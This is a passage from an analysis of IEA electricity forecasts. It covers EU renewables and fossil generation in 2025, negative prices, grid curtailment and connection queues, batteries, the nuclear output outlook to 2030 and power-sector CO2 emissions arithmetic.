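| Solar | +22% | about 11% | 13% | 20% |
| Wind | −2.6% | 10% | 17% | 25% |
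| Hydropower | about −13% | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Nuclear | stable | stable | about 24% | about 21% |
| Gas | about +8% | about −6% | about 16% | about 11% |
| Coal | −6% | −16% | about 10% | about 4% |

### Why gas output rose in a record year for solar

As in India, fossil plants have to generate more when poor weather reduces renewable output, and Europe had low wind speeds and little rain in 2025. Wind output is especially sensitive because the power in wind varies with the cube of its speed, so a 3% drop in wind speed cuts the output of a turbine running below full power by nearly 9%. A slightly calmer year can therefore offset the output added by all the turbines built since the year before.

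Fulghum and colleagues estimate that EU solar output rose by 60 TWh and hydropower fell by 43 TWh. They put EU electricity demand at about the level of world solar output, roughly 2,780 TWh. If EU generation was close to that figure, wind output fell by about 13 TWh, and the declines in wind and hydropower together offset nearly all the solar gain. By the IEA's percentages, renewables as a whole grew by about 13 TWh and demand by about 25 TWh. Nuclear output was stable, so fossil plants had to supply roughly 12 TWh more. If wind and hydropower had matched their 2024 output, fossil generation would have fallen by about 45 TWh.

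The shortfall was probably harder to fill with solar power because solar farms produce most on summer afternoons, whereas wind is usually strongest in winter and dams can release water in the evening. The IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* reported that both gas and coal output rose in the first half of 2025, despite record solar output.

Coal still fell 6% for the year, much less than the average of more than 20% a year in 2023 and 2024. Gas filled more of the gap partly because power companies have to buy an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit. Allowances averaged about €75 in 2025. A typical coal plant emits around 0.9 tonnes per MWh and an efficient gas plant around 0.36, so their allowances cost about €68 and €27 per MWh. Several EU countries are also closing their coal plants under phase-out plans.

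### What the forecast requires

The IEA forecasts that EU demand will grow by 2.3% a year. If generation keeps pace, it will reach about 3,100 TWh in 2030, with renewables supplying about 1,950 TWh, some 620 TWh more than in 2025. A little over half of that increase in renewable output meets higher demand, and the remaining 290 TWh, roughly, displaces fossil fuels. In the forecast, coal output falls by 58% and gas output by 26% between 2025 and 2030, and renewables and nuclear together reach 84% of generation.

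The IEA expects the EU to add more than 400 GW of renewable capacity, net of closures. Solar makes up 70% of this, split about equally between large solar farms and smaller systems such as rooftop panels. But wind probably supplies nearly half of the extra electricity, because its output grows 10% a year, or about 290 TWh in total. If nearly all the non-solar capacity is wind, about 120 GW of new turbines would have to generate that increase, which is 2.4 TWh a year per gigawatt. New solar has to generate only about 0.9 TWh per gigawatt.

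New turbines can reach 2.4 TWh per gigawatt in good locations, and some of the increase would be a recovery from the weak winds of 2025. The bigger risk is that developers build too few turbines. A review for the German government found solar on track for its 2030 target of 215 GW but expected the country to miss its wind targets. Germany will probably not reach its goal of 30 GW of offshore wind until 2032, because grid connections are delayed.

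Wind and hydropower generation together fell by about 56 TWh in 2025. Another such fall would set the decline in fossil generation back by about a year, because the forecast implies an average decline of just under 60 TWh a year. Slower demand growth would speed up the decline. Demand grew by only 0.9% in 2025. If the industrial recovery that the IEA assumes fell short and demand grew by 1.3% a year instead of 2.3%, the EU would need about 150 TWh less electricity in 2030.

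The IEA's July update suggests that the EU's electricity supply is getting cleaner, but not fast enough to reach a low-emissions share of 84% by 2030. According to the trade-press article *IEA Mid-Year Analysis 2026* (2026), the agency expects coal's share to fall below 10% in 2026, for the first time in more than a century, and the low-emissions share to reach about 76% in 2027. The low-emissions share was about 72% in 2025, so it would be rising by around two percentage points a year. Getting from 76% to 84% by 2030 would require nearly three points a year.

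### Why prices fall below zero

Solar farms in the same region all produce most around midday, so each new one competes with those already there. German wind and solar output equalled 123% of the country's demand at 2.30 pm on 29 June 2025, but 3% at 5.45 pm on 15 January.

When wind and solar can meet nearly all demand, wholesale prices drop towards zero, because these plants have no fuel to pay for. Prices go below zero when generators would rather pay buyers to take their electricity than stop producing. A wind farm that receives a subsidy of €60 per MWh still makes money at a price of −€50. Shutting down and restarting a coal or nuclear plant can cost more than running it through a few hours of negative prices. Many rooftop panels keep producing whatever the price, and at the end of 2024 grid operators could not turn down about 40 GW of Germany's 100 GW of solar capacity.

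Negative prices have risen particularly sharply in Spain. Its wholesale price was negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% in 2025, according to the IEA's July update. The 10% almost certainly refers to the first half of 2025, since the accompanying chart, *Fraction of negative hourly wholesale electricity prices in selected regions* (2026), covers only the first six months of each year. An earlier IEA publication, *Prices*, gave 8–9% for the first half of 2025 in Spain, Germany and the Netherlands.

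For all of 2025, the share in Spain was 6%, or about 525 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that the country had passed 500 hours by September, so very few came after that. First-half figures are higher than annual ones because spring brings strong sunshine, full rivers and little need for heating or cooling. Even so, 17% of half a year is about 740 hours, more than in all of 2025.

Negative prices do not have to become more common as renewables grow. In Sweden and Finland, the share of hours with negative prices fell from around 6% in the first half of 2025 to 2% in the first half of 2026, which the IEA attributes to more flexible supply and demand. Finnish district heating companies, for example, can heat water when power is cheap, and they used about 70% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Most European households have less reason to shift their use, because suppliers often set household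 rates in advance.

Low midday prices matter for the forecast because they reduce what a new solar farm can earn. The IEA measures this with the capture rate, the average price a plant receives divided by the average price over all hours. For large solar farms in Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, the rate fell from more than 100% in 2018 to below 60% in 2025. The average German wholesale price was about $100 per MWh in 2025, so a solar farm there selling at market prices received less than $60 per MWh on average. Wind farms generally still have capture rates above 80%, because their output is less concentrated in a few hours.

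Subsidies and fixed-price contracts have protected many solar developers from these low prices, but governments are starting to withdraw some of that protection. Under a 2025 law, for example, Germany suspends subsidies for new systems during negative-price hours in some circumstances. That should reduce unwanted output, but it also makes new solar farms riskier to finance.

### When the lines are full

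A negative price means that the market as a whole has too much electricity, but power lines can also fill up when there is plenty of demand elsewhere. In the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, grid operators curtailed 8.5% of onshore wind output in 2024, up from 6% in 2022. In Germany, the rate for wind has been above 5% since 2022. The German rate for solar reached 2% in 2024, or almost 1.5 TWh, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 TWh a year before 2021. These rates are lower than the roughly 9% in China in the first half of 2026, and they exclude output that owners held back because of low prices.

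Curtailment can directly increase fossil generation. If the power lines can't carry all the wind power from north to south, the grid operator tells a wind farm in the north to produce 100 MW less and a plant in the south, often gas-fired, to produce 100 MW more. Customers usually pay both to compensate the wind farm and to run the other plant.

Building more lines solves this, but it usually takes far longer than the one to five years needed for a solar or wind farm. The world spends about $400 billion a year on grids, and the IEA says this needs to rise by about half by 2030 to meet forecast demand. Prices for major grid components have nearly doubled in five years, so some of the extra money may cover higher prices rather than add capacity. Germany has raised its estimate of the transmission investment it needs by 2045 from €320 billion to €440 billion.

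Eliminating curtailment altogether would make little sense. Customers would have to pay for a line big enough for the sunniest hour of the year, and part of its capacity would go unused most of the time.

### Projects waiting for a connection

Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection. At least 1,700 GW are renewable projects at an advanced stage and more than 600 GW are batteries. Most of the rest are large users such as data centres. The IEA estimates that flexible connection contracts could make room on the existing grid for 750 to 900 GW of advanced-stage projects, and technical upgrades for another 450 to 700 GW, or 1,200 to 1,600 GW in total.

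Flexible contracts work because grids are full for only part of the year. If existing wind farms fill a line in 5% of hours, a new solar farm with an ordinary contract has to wait for a bigger line, because it would have the right to send out its full output in those hours too. With a flexible contract, it can connect now, but the operator may reduce its output when the line is full, usually without compensation. A solar farm often loses little, because lines tend to fill in sunny hours when prices are low. A factory or battery could lose much more if the limits apply when it most needs the connection.

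There is good evidence that flexible contracts help. The French grid operator says they released 18 GW of connection capacity in four years. The Dutch grid operator expects a new contract that guarantees full capacity 85% of the time to free 9 GW. By April 2025, projects totalling more than 70 GW had applied for the Dutch contract. Fifteen EU countries had introduced some form of flexible contract by November 2025.

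Technical upgrades let existing routes carry more power. Operators usually set a line's limit for hot, still weather, when the wires are most likely to overheat and sag. Sensors and forecasts allow them to vary the limit with the weather, and a line can then typically carry 20–30% more for about 90% of the year. This suits wind power, since the wind that turns the turbines also cools the wires. Other devices steer electricity from crowded lines to emptier ones, which freed more than 2 GW in northern England. Operators can also hang better wires on existing towers, in some cases doubling a line's capacity.

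These gains overlap because different upgrades often relieve the same bottleneck. The IEA's separate estimates for six of the technologies add up to between 830 and 1,185 GW, well above its combined estimate of 450 to 700 GW.

Even the combined estimate is uncertain. The IEA calculated it from data on national and regional grids, such as the length and type of lines, and from the results of case studies. It did not model voltage limits, substations or the needs of individual projects, any of which could prevent a connection. For flexible contracts, it extrapolated from public statements by operators, regulators and governments in countries that already use such contracts. *Electricity 2026* also gives two different ranges for these contracts, 750 to 900 GW and 660 to 860 GW.

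Speculative applications make it even harder to estimate how much would be built. Developers sometimes apply in several places for one project, or reserve capacity they may never use. German network operators received 9,710 requests to connect large batteries in 2024, totalling about 400 GW, several times the country's peak demand. Amprion, one of these operators, reported that developers dropped 65% of the battery projects in its queue after it introduced a €50,000 processing fee. In the United States, by the end of 2024, developers had built only 8% of the battery projects they had applied to connect between 2000 and 2019.

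The IEA leaves out early-stage projects and those it considers unlikely, which should remove many speculative ones. But the 1,200 to 1,600 GW is an estimate of how much capacity the grid could take, not a forecast of how much will be built. Many of the projects would be solar farms with flexible contracts, and they would produce at the same time as existing ones, so they would add less electricity than their capacity suggests.

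### What batteries can and cannot shift

A solar farm with a battery can make better use of a crowded line by storing some of its midday output and sending it after sunset, when the line has room.

Fulghum and colleagues estimate that the world installed 250 GWh of batteries in 2025, 46% more than the year before. They calculate that these batteries could move 14% of that year's 636 TWh increase in solar output from midday to other hours. They appear to assume that every battery charges and discharges fully once a day, which would shift about 91 TWh a year, or about 3% of all solar output. Real batteries would shift somewhat less because they lose energy in each cycle and some are used part of the time for other services, such as keeping the grid's frequency steady.

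The share could still rise quickly. Chile and Australia installed enough batteries in 2025 to shift more than half of their new solar output. Fulghum and colleagues report that battery costs fell by 45% in 2025, after falling by 20% in 2024. The IEA reports a fall of only 8% for lithium-ion battery packs in 2025, probably because its figure includes packs for cars as well as power grids.

Large price differences also encourage investment in batteries. During the heatwaves of June 2026, the gap between midday and evening prices reached $600 per MWh in several European markets. Each new battery narrows that gap slightly by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, so later projects may earn less unless solar capacity grows as fast as battery capacity.

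Batteries are much less useful for moving electricity from summer to winter. Large batteries in Germany can run at full power for about an hour and a half on average. All 250 GWh of batteries installed worldwide in 2025 could meet the EU's average demand for about 47 minutes, while a calm, dark spell in winter can last for days.

Developers do not build batteries for seasonal storage mainly because of the cost. Suppose a battery costs $150 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 15 years. If it runs once a day, each kilowatt-hour it delivers costs about 3 cents, before losses and interest. If it charges in summer and discharges in winter, it runs only 15 times, and each kilowatt-hour costs about $10.

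Gas plants therefore remain important in winter, even as they run less over the year. The German government planned to hold tenders in 2026 for up to 12 GW of plants that can produce on demand, of which 10 GW must be able to run for long periods. Such plants could stand idle for most of the year and so add little to annual gas-fired generation, but their owners would probably need to be paid to keep them available.

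## Nuclear power: the 2025 record and the growth forecast to 2030

The IEA expects nuclear output to stay roughly level in the European Union and the United States, which together produce about half of the world's nuclear electricity. Most of the 2.8% annual growth it forecasts worldwide must therefore come from Asia.

The world's reactors generated 2,850 TWh in 2025, a record, but only 33 TWh (1.2%) more than in 2024. The IEA credits restarts in Japan, higher output in France and new reactors in China and elsewhere. Its growth rates imply that China added about 35 TWh, France about 11 TWh and Japan about 9 TWh. Together they added about 55 TWh, so output elsewhere must have fallen by about 22 TWh. Belgium closed three reactors during the year, Taiwan closed its last one, and Korean output fell by 1.5%.

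### Why the counts differ

The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), a statistical review by the industry's trade body, gives nuclear output in 2025 as 2,702 TWh, about 150 TWh below the IEA's figure. The two organisations report similar increases (35 and 33 TWh). The gap between their totals is 5–6% in both 2024 and 2025, roughly the share of its output that a nuclear plant uses itself, so the IEA's figure is almost certainly gross and the association's net.

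The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026*, an annual review by independent analysts who doubt nuclear power's prospects, puts the net total at 2,703 TWh, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Green is an anti-nuclear campaigner, but the figure is within 1 TWh of the trade body's.

The two differ more on capacity. The association counts 400 GW of operable reactors at the end of 2025 and the Status Report counts 369 GW, because the Status Report leaves out reactors in long-term outage, most of them in Japan. The association's average capacity factor (actual output divided by what the reactors would produce at full power all year) was 83.7%, but this covers only reactors that generated electricity during the year. A 369 GW fleet running at 83.7% would produce 2,706 TWh a year, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

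The choice between gross and net output also affects the year in which solar overtakes nuclear. *Solar surpasses nuclear power globally for first time* (Bellini, 2026) reports that solar overtook nuclear in 2025 by the Status Report's count, whereas the IEA expects this in 2026. Ember's solar figure for 2025, 2,778 TWh, is higher than net nuclear output but lower than gross.

### Record output and a shrinking share

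Green reports that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from a peak of 17.5% in 1996 to 8.8% in 2025, the lowest in nearly half a century. To match its 1996 share in 2025, nuclear power would have had to generate about 5,600 TWh, almost twice its actual output.

Annual nuclear output has stayed about the same for two decades while total electricity generation has grown. The previous peak was 2,660 TWh in 2006, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025). Output first passed that peak in 2024, by 7 TWh, and in 2025 it was only 1.6% above it.

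Nuclear output would not have reached a record in 2025 without China. According to the Status Report, output outside China fell by 0.2% that year, leaving it 14% (369 TWh) below its 2006 level. Japan shut down its whole fleet after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011 and has restarted less than half of it, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

Mycle Schneider, who oversees the Status Report, called the 2024 record "insignificant in the system context" in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The IEA's figures support this view, with renewable output growing about 27 times as much as nuclear output. Green's comparison of the 693 GW of renewable capacity installed in 2025 with a 1.5 GW increase in nuclear capacity, a ratio of 462 to 1, exaggerates the gap. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces several times as much electricity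 as a gigawatt of solar, and output also rises when existing plants run more.

### Where the IEA expects growth

The output figures and growth rates below come from the annex to *Electricity 2026*, and the changes are calculated from them.

| Region | Nuclear, 2024 (TWh) | Nuclear, 2025 (TWh) | Nuclear, 2030 (TWh) | Change 2025–2030 (TWh) | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 818 | 849 | 1,214 | +365 | 7.4% |
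| Europe | 785 | 777 | 812 | +35 | 0.9% |
| Africa | 8 | 10 | 26 | +16 | 22.3% |
| Americas | 941 | 941 | 952 | +11 | 0.2% |
| Middle East | 48 | 50 | 52 | +2 | 1.1% |
| Eurasia | 218 | 223 | 222 | −1 | −0.1% |
| World | 2,817 | 2,850 | 3,279 | +429 | 2.8% |

Asia Pacific accounts for 85% of the increase, and China alone for about 40%. The IEA expects China's share of world nuclear output to rise from 17% to 20% by 2030, while the American share falls from 29% to 25% and the EU's from 23% to 20%. Output in Europe grows slightly even though the EU's does not, probably because the IEA's European region includes Türkiye, which is building its first nuclear plant. Egypt's first reactors would explain most of the growth in Africa.

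The forecast growth rate for nuclear output is more than double the 2021–2025 rate of 1.3% a year. China is raising output mainly by building reactors, Japan by restarting idle ones, and France by getting more from those already running.

### New reactors in China

A 1 GW reactor that runs at the world average capacity factor generates about 7.3 TWh a year. If it starts in July, it adds about half of that in its first calendar year and the rest in the next. The forecast increase of 429 TWh equals the output of almost 60 such reactors.

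The IEA expects almost 30 GW of new Chinese reactors to start from 2026 to 2030. Running for a full year, they should together produce about 220 TWh. The IEA's growth rate and shares imply an increase of only 160 to 170 TWh by 2030, which allows for some delays and for reactors that start late in the period.

China already has enough reactors under construction to meet its forecast growth to 2030. It had 64 operable reactors and was building another 37 with a combined capacity of about 42 GW, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). To meet the forecast, about 70% of that 42 GW has to be running by the end of 2030. Zhangzhou 2, which China connected to the grid in 2025, took 62 months to build. At that pace, any reactor begun by the end of October 2025 would be finished by the end of 2030.

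India's Rajasthan 7, which also started up in 2025, took 163 months to build. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's shorter construction times to building standard designs in series, with crews and suppliers moving from one reactor to the next. China also builds reactors for less than a fifth of what they cost in the United States and Europe, according to BloombergNEF figures in Energy Connects' *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype*. The newest plant in the United States, Vogtle in Georgia, was finished years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

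India is the other country where new reactors matter most. The IEA puts growth in India's nuclear generation at 15% a year in the supply chapter and 12% in the chapter on India. From a base of roughly 55 TWh, the higher rate would add about 55 TWh by 2030 and the lower rate about 40 TWh. India opened its nuclear industry to private companies in December 2025 and aims to have 100 GW of reactors by 2047. However, a plant that a private company starts now is unlikely to generate much electricity before the 2030s.

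### Restarts in Japan

Restarting a reactor avoids most of the construction that a new one needs, but the owner still has to satisfy the regulator and win local consent. By early 2026, 14 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted under the safety standards introduced after the Fukushima accident.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the country's largest nuclear plant, is an example of this process. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, shut Unit 6 in March 2012. The company had completed the technical preparations for a restart when the governor of Niigata Prefecture agreed to it in November 2025. The prefectural assembly backed the governor in December, and the regulator approved start-up on 21 January 2026. Unit 6 has a capacity of 1.36 GW, so a full year of operation should add about 10 TWh. Unit 7, the same size, has passed its safety screening but cannot restart yet because it missed an October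 2025 deadline for building an anti-terrorism back-up facility.

The IEA expects Japanese nuclear output to grow by 14% a year to 2030 if restarts go as planned, which would nearly double it. The 14 running reactors generate about 97 TWh a year, assuming they average 0.95 GW each and match the world capacity factor. On that estimate, the forecast implies roughly 90 TWh more a year by 2030, equivalent to restarting 12 GW of reactors.

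The restarts that the IEA describes would add much less than that. Unit 6, Tomari 3 (which its owner hopes to run from 2027) and Tokai 2 (where safety work was due to finish in 2026) have a combined capacity of about 3.3 GW and could generate about 24 TWh a year. Adding Unit 7 brings this to 34 TWh. Shorter inspections at the reactors already running could supply some of the difference, but the forecast probably also needs several more restarts. That looks optimistic, given that Japan restarted only 14 reactors in the 15 years after the accident.

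### Better availability and longer lives in France

France has raised its nuclear output mainly by repairing and maintaining existing reactors. Its fleet has a capacity of about 63 GW, so each extra percentage point of running time adds about 5.5 TWh a year, three quarters of the output of a new 1 GW reactor. In 2024, as reactors returned from long outages, French nuclear output rose by 40 TWh, the annual output of five or six new 1 GW reactors.

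France's nuclear output rose by another 3% in 2025, to its highest level since 2019. Better management of outages and the new Flamanville 3 reactor, which was connected to the grid at the end of 2024, helped raise output. Construction of the reactor began in 2007 and was due to finish in 2012, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation.

French nuclear output has less room to grow now that the fleet has recovered from a bad period. The IEA lists France among the sources of growth to 2030 in its supply chapter, but its chapter on France is based on the assumption that output dips slightly in 2026 and then returns to the 2025 level. Reactors also have to reduce output when demand is weak and solar output is high. In July and August 2025, hourly nuclear output in France fell up to 13% below the daily average at such times. Hot weather also led operators to cut output at 17 of the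 18 French plants during the summer, because the plants need river or sea water for cooling.

Extending a reactor's life does not raise output, but it avoids losing about 7.3 TWh a year for each gigawatt of capacity. This matters most in countries with old fleets, such as France, where reactors are about 40 years old on average, and the United States, where they are almost 45. The World Nuclear Association finds no general decline in capacity factors with age, and 46 operable reactors started up more than 50 years ago. The reactors that closed in 2025 were 48.7 years old on average, but most closed for political rather than technical reasons. Belgium closed three that year, two of them in October and November, months after its parliament had repealed the law requiring a phase-out.

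### How much delay the forecast can absorb

Reactors now under construction should add 54 GW by 2030, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). A little under 30 GW of that is in China. The other 25 GW or so would generate around 190 TWh a year, measured as gross output, as the IEA does. The IEA expects generation outside China and Japan to grow by about 175 TWh. To meet that forecast, nearly all the reactors being built outside China would have to be running by early 2030, and very few old reactors could close.

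Past projects give little reason to expect new reactors to be finished on time. The 16 reactors connected worldwide from 2023 to 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build, or 9.1 years excluding one extreme case. In 2025 more than a third of the 63 projects under construction were behind schedule, and 14 reported growing delays, according to The Energy Mix's *'Revival' interrupted* (2025), an article on that year's Status Report. Russia is building 22 reactors abroad, and sanctions have delayed some of them.

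If half of the 25 GW were delayed beyond 2030, world nuclear output in 2030 would be about 95 TWh below the forecast, and average growth would be 2.2% a year instead of 2.8%. If Japan also restarted only the four reactors described above, growth would be about 1.9%, still faster than in the past five years. The combined shortfall of 150 TWh would be 0.4% of world generation, so it would hardly affect the forecast that renewables and nuclear together reach half of that generation.

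### The July 2026 revision

In July the IEA forecast that nuclear output would grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, because of delays to new reactors and maintenance outages, and then by more than 4% in 2027. If output grows by 1% in 2026 and slightly over 4% in 2027, it will reach about 3,000 TWh, about 12 TWh less than if it grew by 2.8% in both years. Most of the 2026 gap from that steady path would therefore close by 2027.

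The IEA does not name the delayed reactors, but the list of those that did start narrows the possibilities. Only two reactors worldwide connected to a grid in the first half of 2026, both in China. Mochovce 4 in Slovakia, which the IEA had expected to begin operating during the year, did not connect in that period, and neither did the first reactors in Bangladesh and Türkiye. China was behind the forecast pace of around 6 GW a year, although several reactors often start within a few months of each other.

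Restarts added more reactors than new construction did. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026) put the number of operating reactors at 404 in January, and by July it was 411. Two of the seven added were new, so the other five must have returned from long-term outage. One of those five was in Japan, probably Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6.

Belgium's reactor closures in 2025 also hold back growth in world nuclear generation in 2026, by perhaps a third of a percentage point. The IEA puts worldwide retirements in 2025 at 3 GW, two thirds of it in Belgium. Those 2 GW would produce about 15 TWh in a typical year, and most of the loss falls in 2026 because two of the three Belgian reactors ran into autumn 2025.

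The expected rebound in 2027 depends on new reactors in China and India, the delayed projects, and continued strong output in the United States and France. Growth of 4% would add about 115 TWh, more than three times the increase in 2025. Some of the delayed projects seem quite likely to be delayed by another year.

### Sceptics and optimists

Green sees no prospect of significant growth and expects nuclear's share to keep falling. The IEA also forecasts a slightly lower share in 2030, but output now seems unlikely to stagnate before then. Seventy-three reactors were under construction in July 2026, ten more than a year earlier and the most since 1987. About half are in China, where delays are less common.

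The fleet's age is a better argument for the sceptics. The average operating reactor is about 33 years old, and closures will probably become more frequent, so the industry will need to build more each year just to replace the reactors that close. The United Kingdom could have only one reactor left by the end of the decade unless operators extend the lives of the others.

The World Nuclear Association (2026) calculates that world nuclear capacity could reach 1,457 GW by 2050, more than three times today's level. About 559 GW of that comes from government targets beyond the projects already identified. The association also assumes that the existing fleet keeps running, although the average reactor operating today will be about 57 years old in 2050. To triple capacity, construction starts would have to rise to about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s.

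These long-range arguments have little effect on the forecast for 2030. Work began on eight reactors in the first half of 2026, but even if they were built as quickly as Zhangzhou 2, they would not be ready until 2031.

### Why small modular reactors come too late

Small modular reactors (SMRs) usually have a capacity of up to 300 megawatts, less than a third of a large reactor's, so each requires less money up front. Developers hope that making components in factories and assembling them on site will shorten construction and make each reactor cheaper as production grows. But these savings from repetition come only after companies have built several reactors of the same design, and the cost of the first includes finishing the engineering.

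Two small reactors operate today, one in Russia and one in China, with a combined capacity of about 0.2 GW. Neither is strictly modular. Green counts five more under construction in Russia, China, Canada and Uzbekistan, totalling less than 1 GW. If all five ran throughout 2030, they would generate about 7 TWh, or 0.02% of the world's electricity.

The Canadian project, at Darlington in Ontario, will miss that date. In November 2026 its owner, Ontario Power Generation, said the first unit would start later than the planned October 2030 and exceed its budget of 7.7 billion Canadian dollars, as quoted in Decouple's *Ontario Power Generation (OPG) Acknowledges the West’s First SMR is Behind Schedule* (2026). The company blamed GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering work on the reactor and expects to largely complete a new assessment by mid-2027. Even on the original schedule, the 300-megawatt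 unit would have generated only about 0.5 TWh in 2030.

In the United States, the IEA expects the first new small modular reactors (SMRs) just after its forecast period ends in 2030. The nuclear regulator has allowed early construction work on two SMRs at the Palisades site in Michigan before it issues full approval, according to nuclear-news' *Is the much-hyped small nuclear reactor juggernaut REALLY picking up speed?* (2026). The same article reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency now expects SMRs to provide up to 28% of new nuclear capacity by 2060, compared with 24% in its previous high estimate.

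Most of the electricity that technology companies could receive under their nuclear contracts before 2030 would come from existing large reactors, not SMRs. The table uses the list in *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), a report for the consultancy E3 Analytics.

| Company | Existing plants and restarts | Small modular reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Clinton and Vistra plants, from 2027 | TerraPower and Oklo, 2030s |
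| Amazon | Susquehanna, 1.9 GW, from 2029 | X-energy, target of 5 GW by 2039 |
| Google | Duane Arnold restart, 0.6 GW, 2029 | Kairos Power, 0.5 GW by 2035 |
| Microsoft | Crane restart, 0.8 GW, late 2027 | none listed |

Buying power from a plant that already runs, as Amazon will from Susquehanna, changes who pays for the electricity but does not increase output, although a long contract may persuade an owner to keep a plant open. The two restarts, Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) and Duane Arnold, would together add about 10 TWh a year, almost as much as the entire increase the IEA expects in the Americas by 2030.

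## Power-sector emissions: why the total stays flat

In the forecast, fossil plants generate slightly more electricity in 2030 than in 2025 but emit slightly less CO2, because more of their output comes from gas and less from coal and oil. The IEA puts the power sector's CO2 emissions at 13,886 million tonnes (Mt) in 2025 and 13,644 Mt in 2030, and calls this a plateau. Power generation is the largest source of energy-related emissions and accounts for around 40% of worldwide emissions.

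### Generation times CO2 intensity

Emissions equal the amount of electricity generated multiplied by its CO2 intensity, which is the average number of grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). The average includes wind farms, reactors and other plants that burn no fossil fuel. One TWh at 1 g/kWh produces 1,000 tonnes of CO2, so the IEA's figures give:

- 2025: 32,001 TWh × 435 g/kWh = about 13,920 Mt
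- 2030: 37,875 TWh × 360 g/kWh = about 13,635 Mt

These results differ slightly from the published totals because the IEA rounds the intensities.

Generation grows by 3.4% a year and emissions intensity falls by 3.7% a year, so emissions fall by a little under 0.4% a year, or 242 Mt (1.7%) over five years. The IEA's July forecast of a 1% rise in 2026, about 140 Mt, is more than half the size of that five-year decline.

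Emissions stay nearly flat because two large changes almost offset each other. If intensity stayed at its 2025 level, the growth in generation would raise annual emissions by about 2,550 Mt by 2030. The forecast fall in intensity removes about 2,790 Mt. An error of one tenth in either figure would be bigger than the forecast decline in emissions.

Intensity also has to fall faster than it has so far. According to the IEA, it fell by 2.6% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Over the past decade it fell by 14%, or about 1.5% a year. If it kept falling at 3% a year while generation grew as forecast, emissions in 2030 would be about 230 Mt higher than in 2025.

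Most of the improvement comes from fossil fuels' share of generation falling from 58% to 49%. But the shift from coal and oil to gas determines whether emissions rise or fall. Fossil output increases by about 120 TWh, which would add 90 Mt if the fuel mix stayed the same, but the shift to gas removes about 330 Mt.

### How much each fuel emits

A plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour depend on the carbon in its fuel and how much fuel it burns. For the same amount of heat, natural gas releases 43% less CO2 than bituminous coal and 27% less than heating oil, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *How much carbon dioxide is produced when different fuels are burned?* Gas plants also tend to be more efficient. At the average efficiency of American steam plants in 2014, burning bituminous coal produced about 940 g of CO2 per kWh, according to the US Energy Information Administration's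 *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour when generating electricity*. An efficient gas plant emits about 360 g/kWh.

World-average emission factors of 950 g/kWh for coal, 450 for gas and 700 for oil and other non-renewables reproduce the IEA's totals for both years to within 0.3%. These factors are estimates, since the IEA's tables do not include them. They imply that coal emissions fall by about 450 Mt by 2030 and emissions from oil and other non-renewables by 230 Mt, while gas emissions rise by about 420 Mt.

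### Where emissions rise and fall

The emissions below come from the annex to *Electricity 2026*. The other columns are calculated from the annex.

| Region | Emissions, 2025 (Mt) | Emissions, 2030 (Mt) | Change (Mt) | Change in generation | Intensity, 2025 (g/kWh) | Intensity, 2030 (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 9,213 | 9,362 | +149 | +25% | 548 | 446 |
| Americas | 1,979 | 1,825 | −154 | +10% | 275 | 231 |
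| Middle East | 854 | 856 | +2 | +14% | 531 | 465 |
| Europe | 758 | 470 | −288 | +11% | 194 | 108 |
| Eurasia | 599 | 632 | +33 | +9% | 397 | 386 |
| Africa | 482 | 499 | +17 | +19% | 496 | 430 |
| World | 13,886 | 13,644 | −242 | +18% | 434 | 360 |

Emissions are forecast to fall by 442 Mt in Europe and the Americas and rise by 201 Mt elsewhere. (The net fall of 241 Mt differs from the forecast world decline because of rounding.) If emissions in Europe and the Americas stayed level, the world total would rise by 1.4% over the five years.

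A rise of 1.4% would still be close to a plateau. Slower emissions growth in Asia Pacific, which produces two thirds of the world's power-sector emissions, keeps the total from growing much faster. The region's emissions rose by 216 Mt in 2024, more than the IEA expects them to rise over the next five years.

Europe's emissions fall the most, although the region produced only 5% of the total in 2025. More than two thirds of its reduction comes from burning less coal, and most of the rest from burning less gas. If Europe's emissions kept falling by 58 Mt a year after 2030, they would reach zero in about eight years, and any further decline would have to come from other regions.

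Emissions in the Americas fall by 154 Mt. Lower coal output removes about 250 Mt, but more gas generation adds about 130 Mt. Burning less oil accounts for most of the remaining reduction. The United States probably provides about 100 Mt of the region's fall, although its emissions rose by 4.3% in 2025 as coal plants ran more.

Eurasia's emissions intensity hardly changes because gas supplies most of its additional electricity. In Africa, renewables supply more than half of the growth and intensity falls by 13%, but generation grows by 19%, so emissions still rise.

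### China, India and Southeast Asia

The intensities and growth rates below are the IEA's, except the emissions growth for Southeast Asia, which is an estimate based on the region's intensity and demand growth.

| | Intensity, 2025 (g/kWh) | Intensity, 2030 (g/kWh) | Average annual change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 530 | 415 | −0.2% |
| India | 695 | 585 | +2.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 640 | 615 | about +4.5% |
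| European Union | 170 | 90 | −11% |

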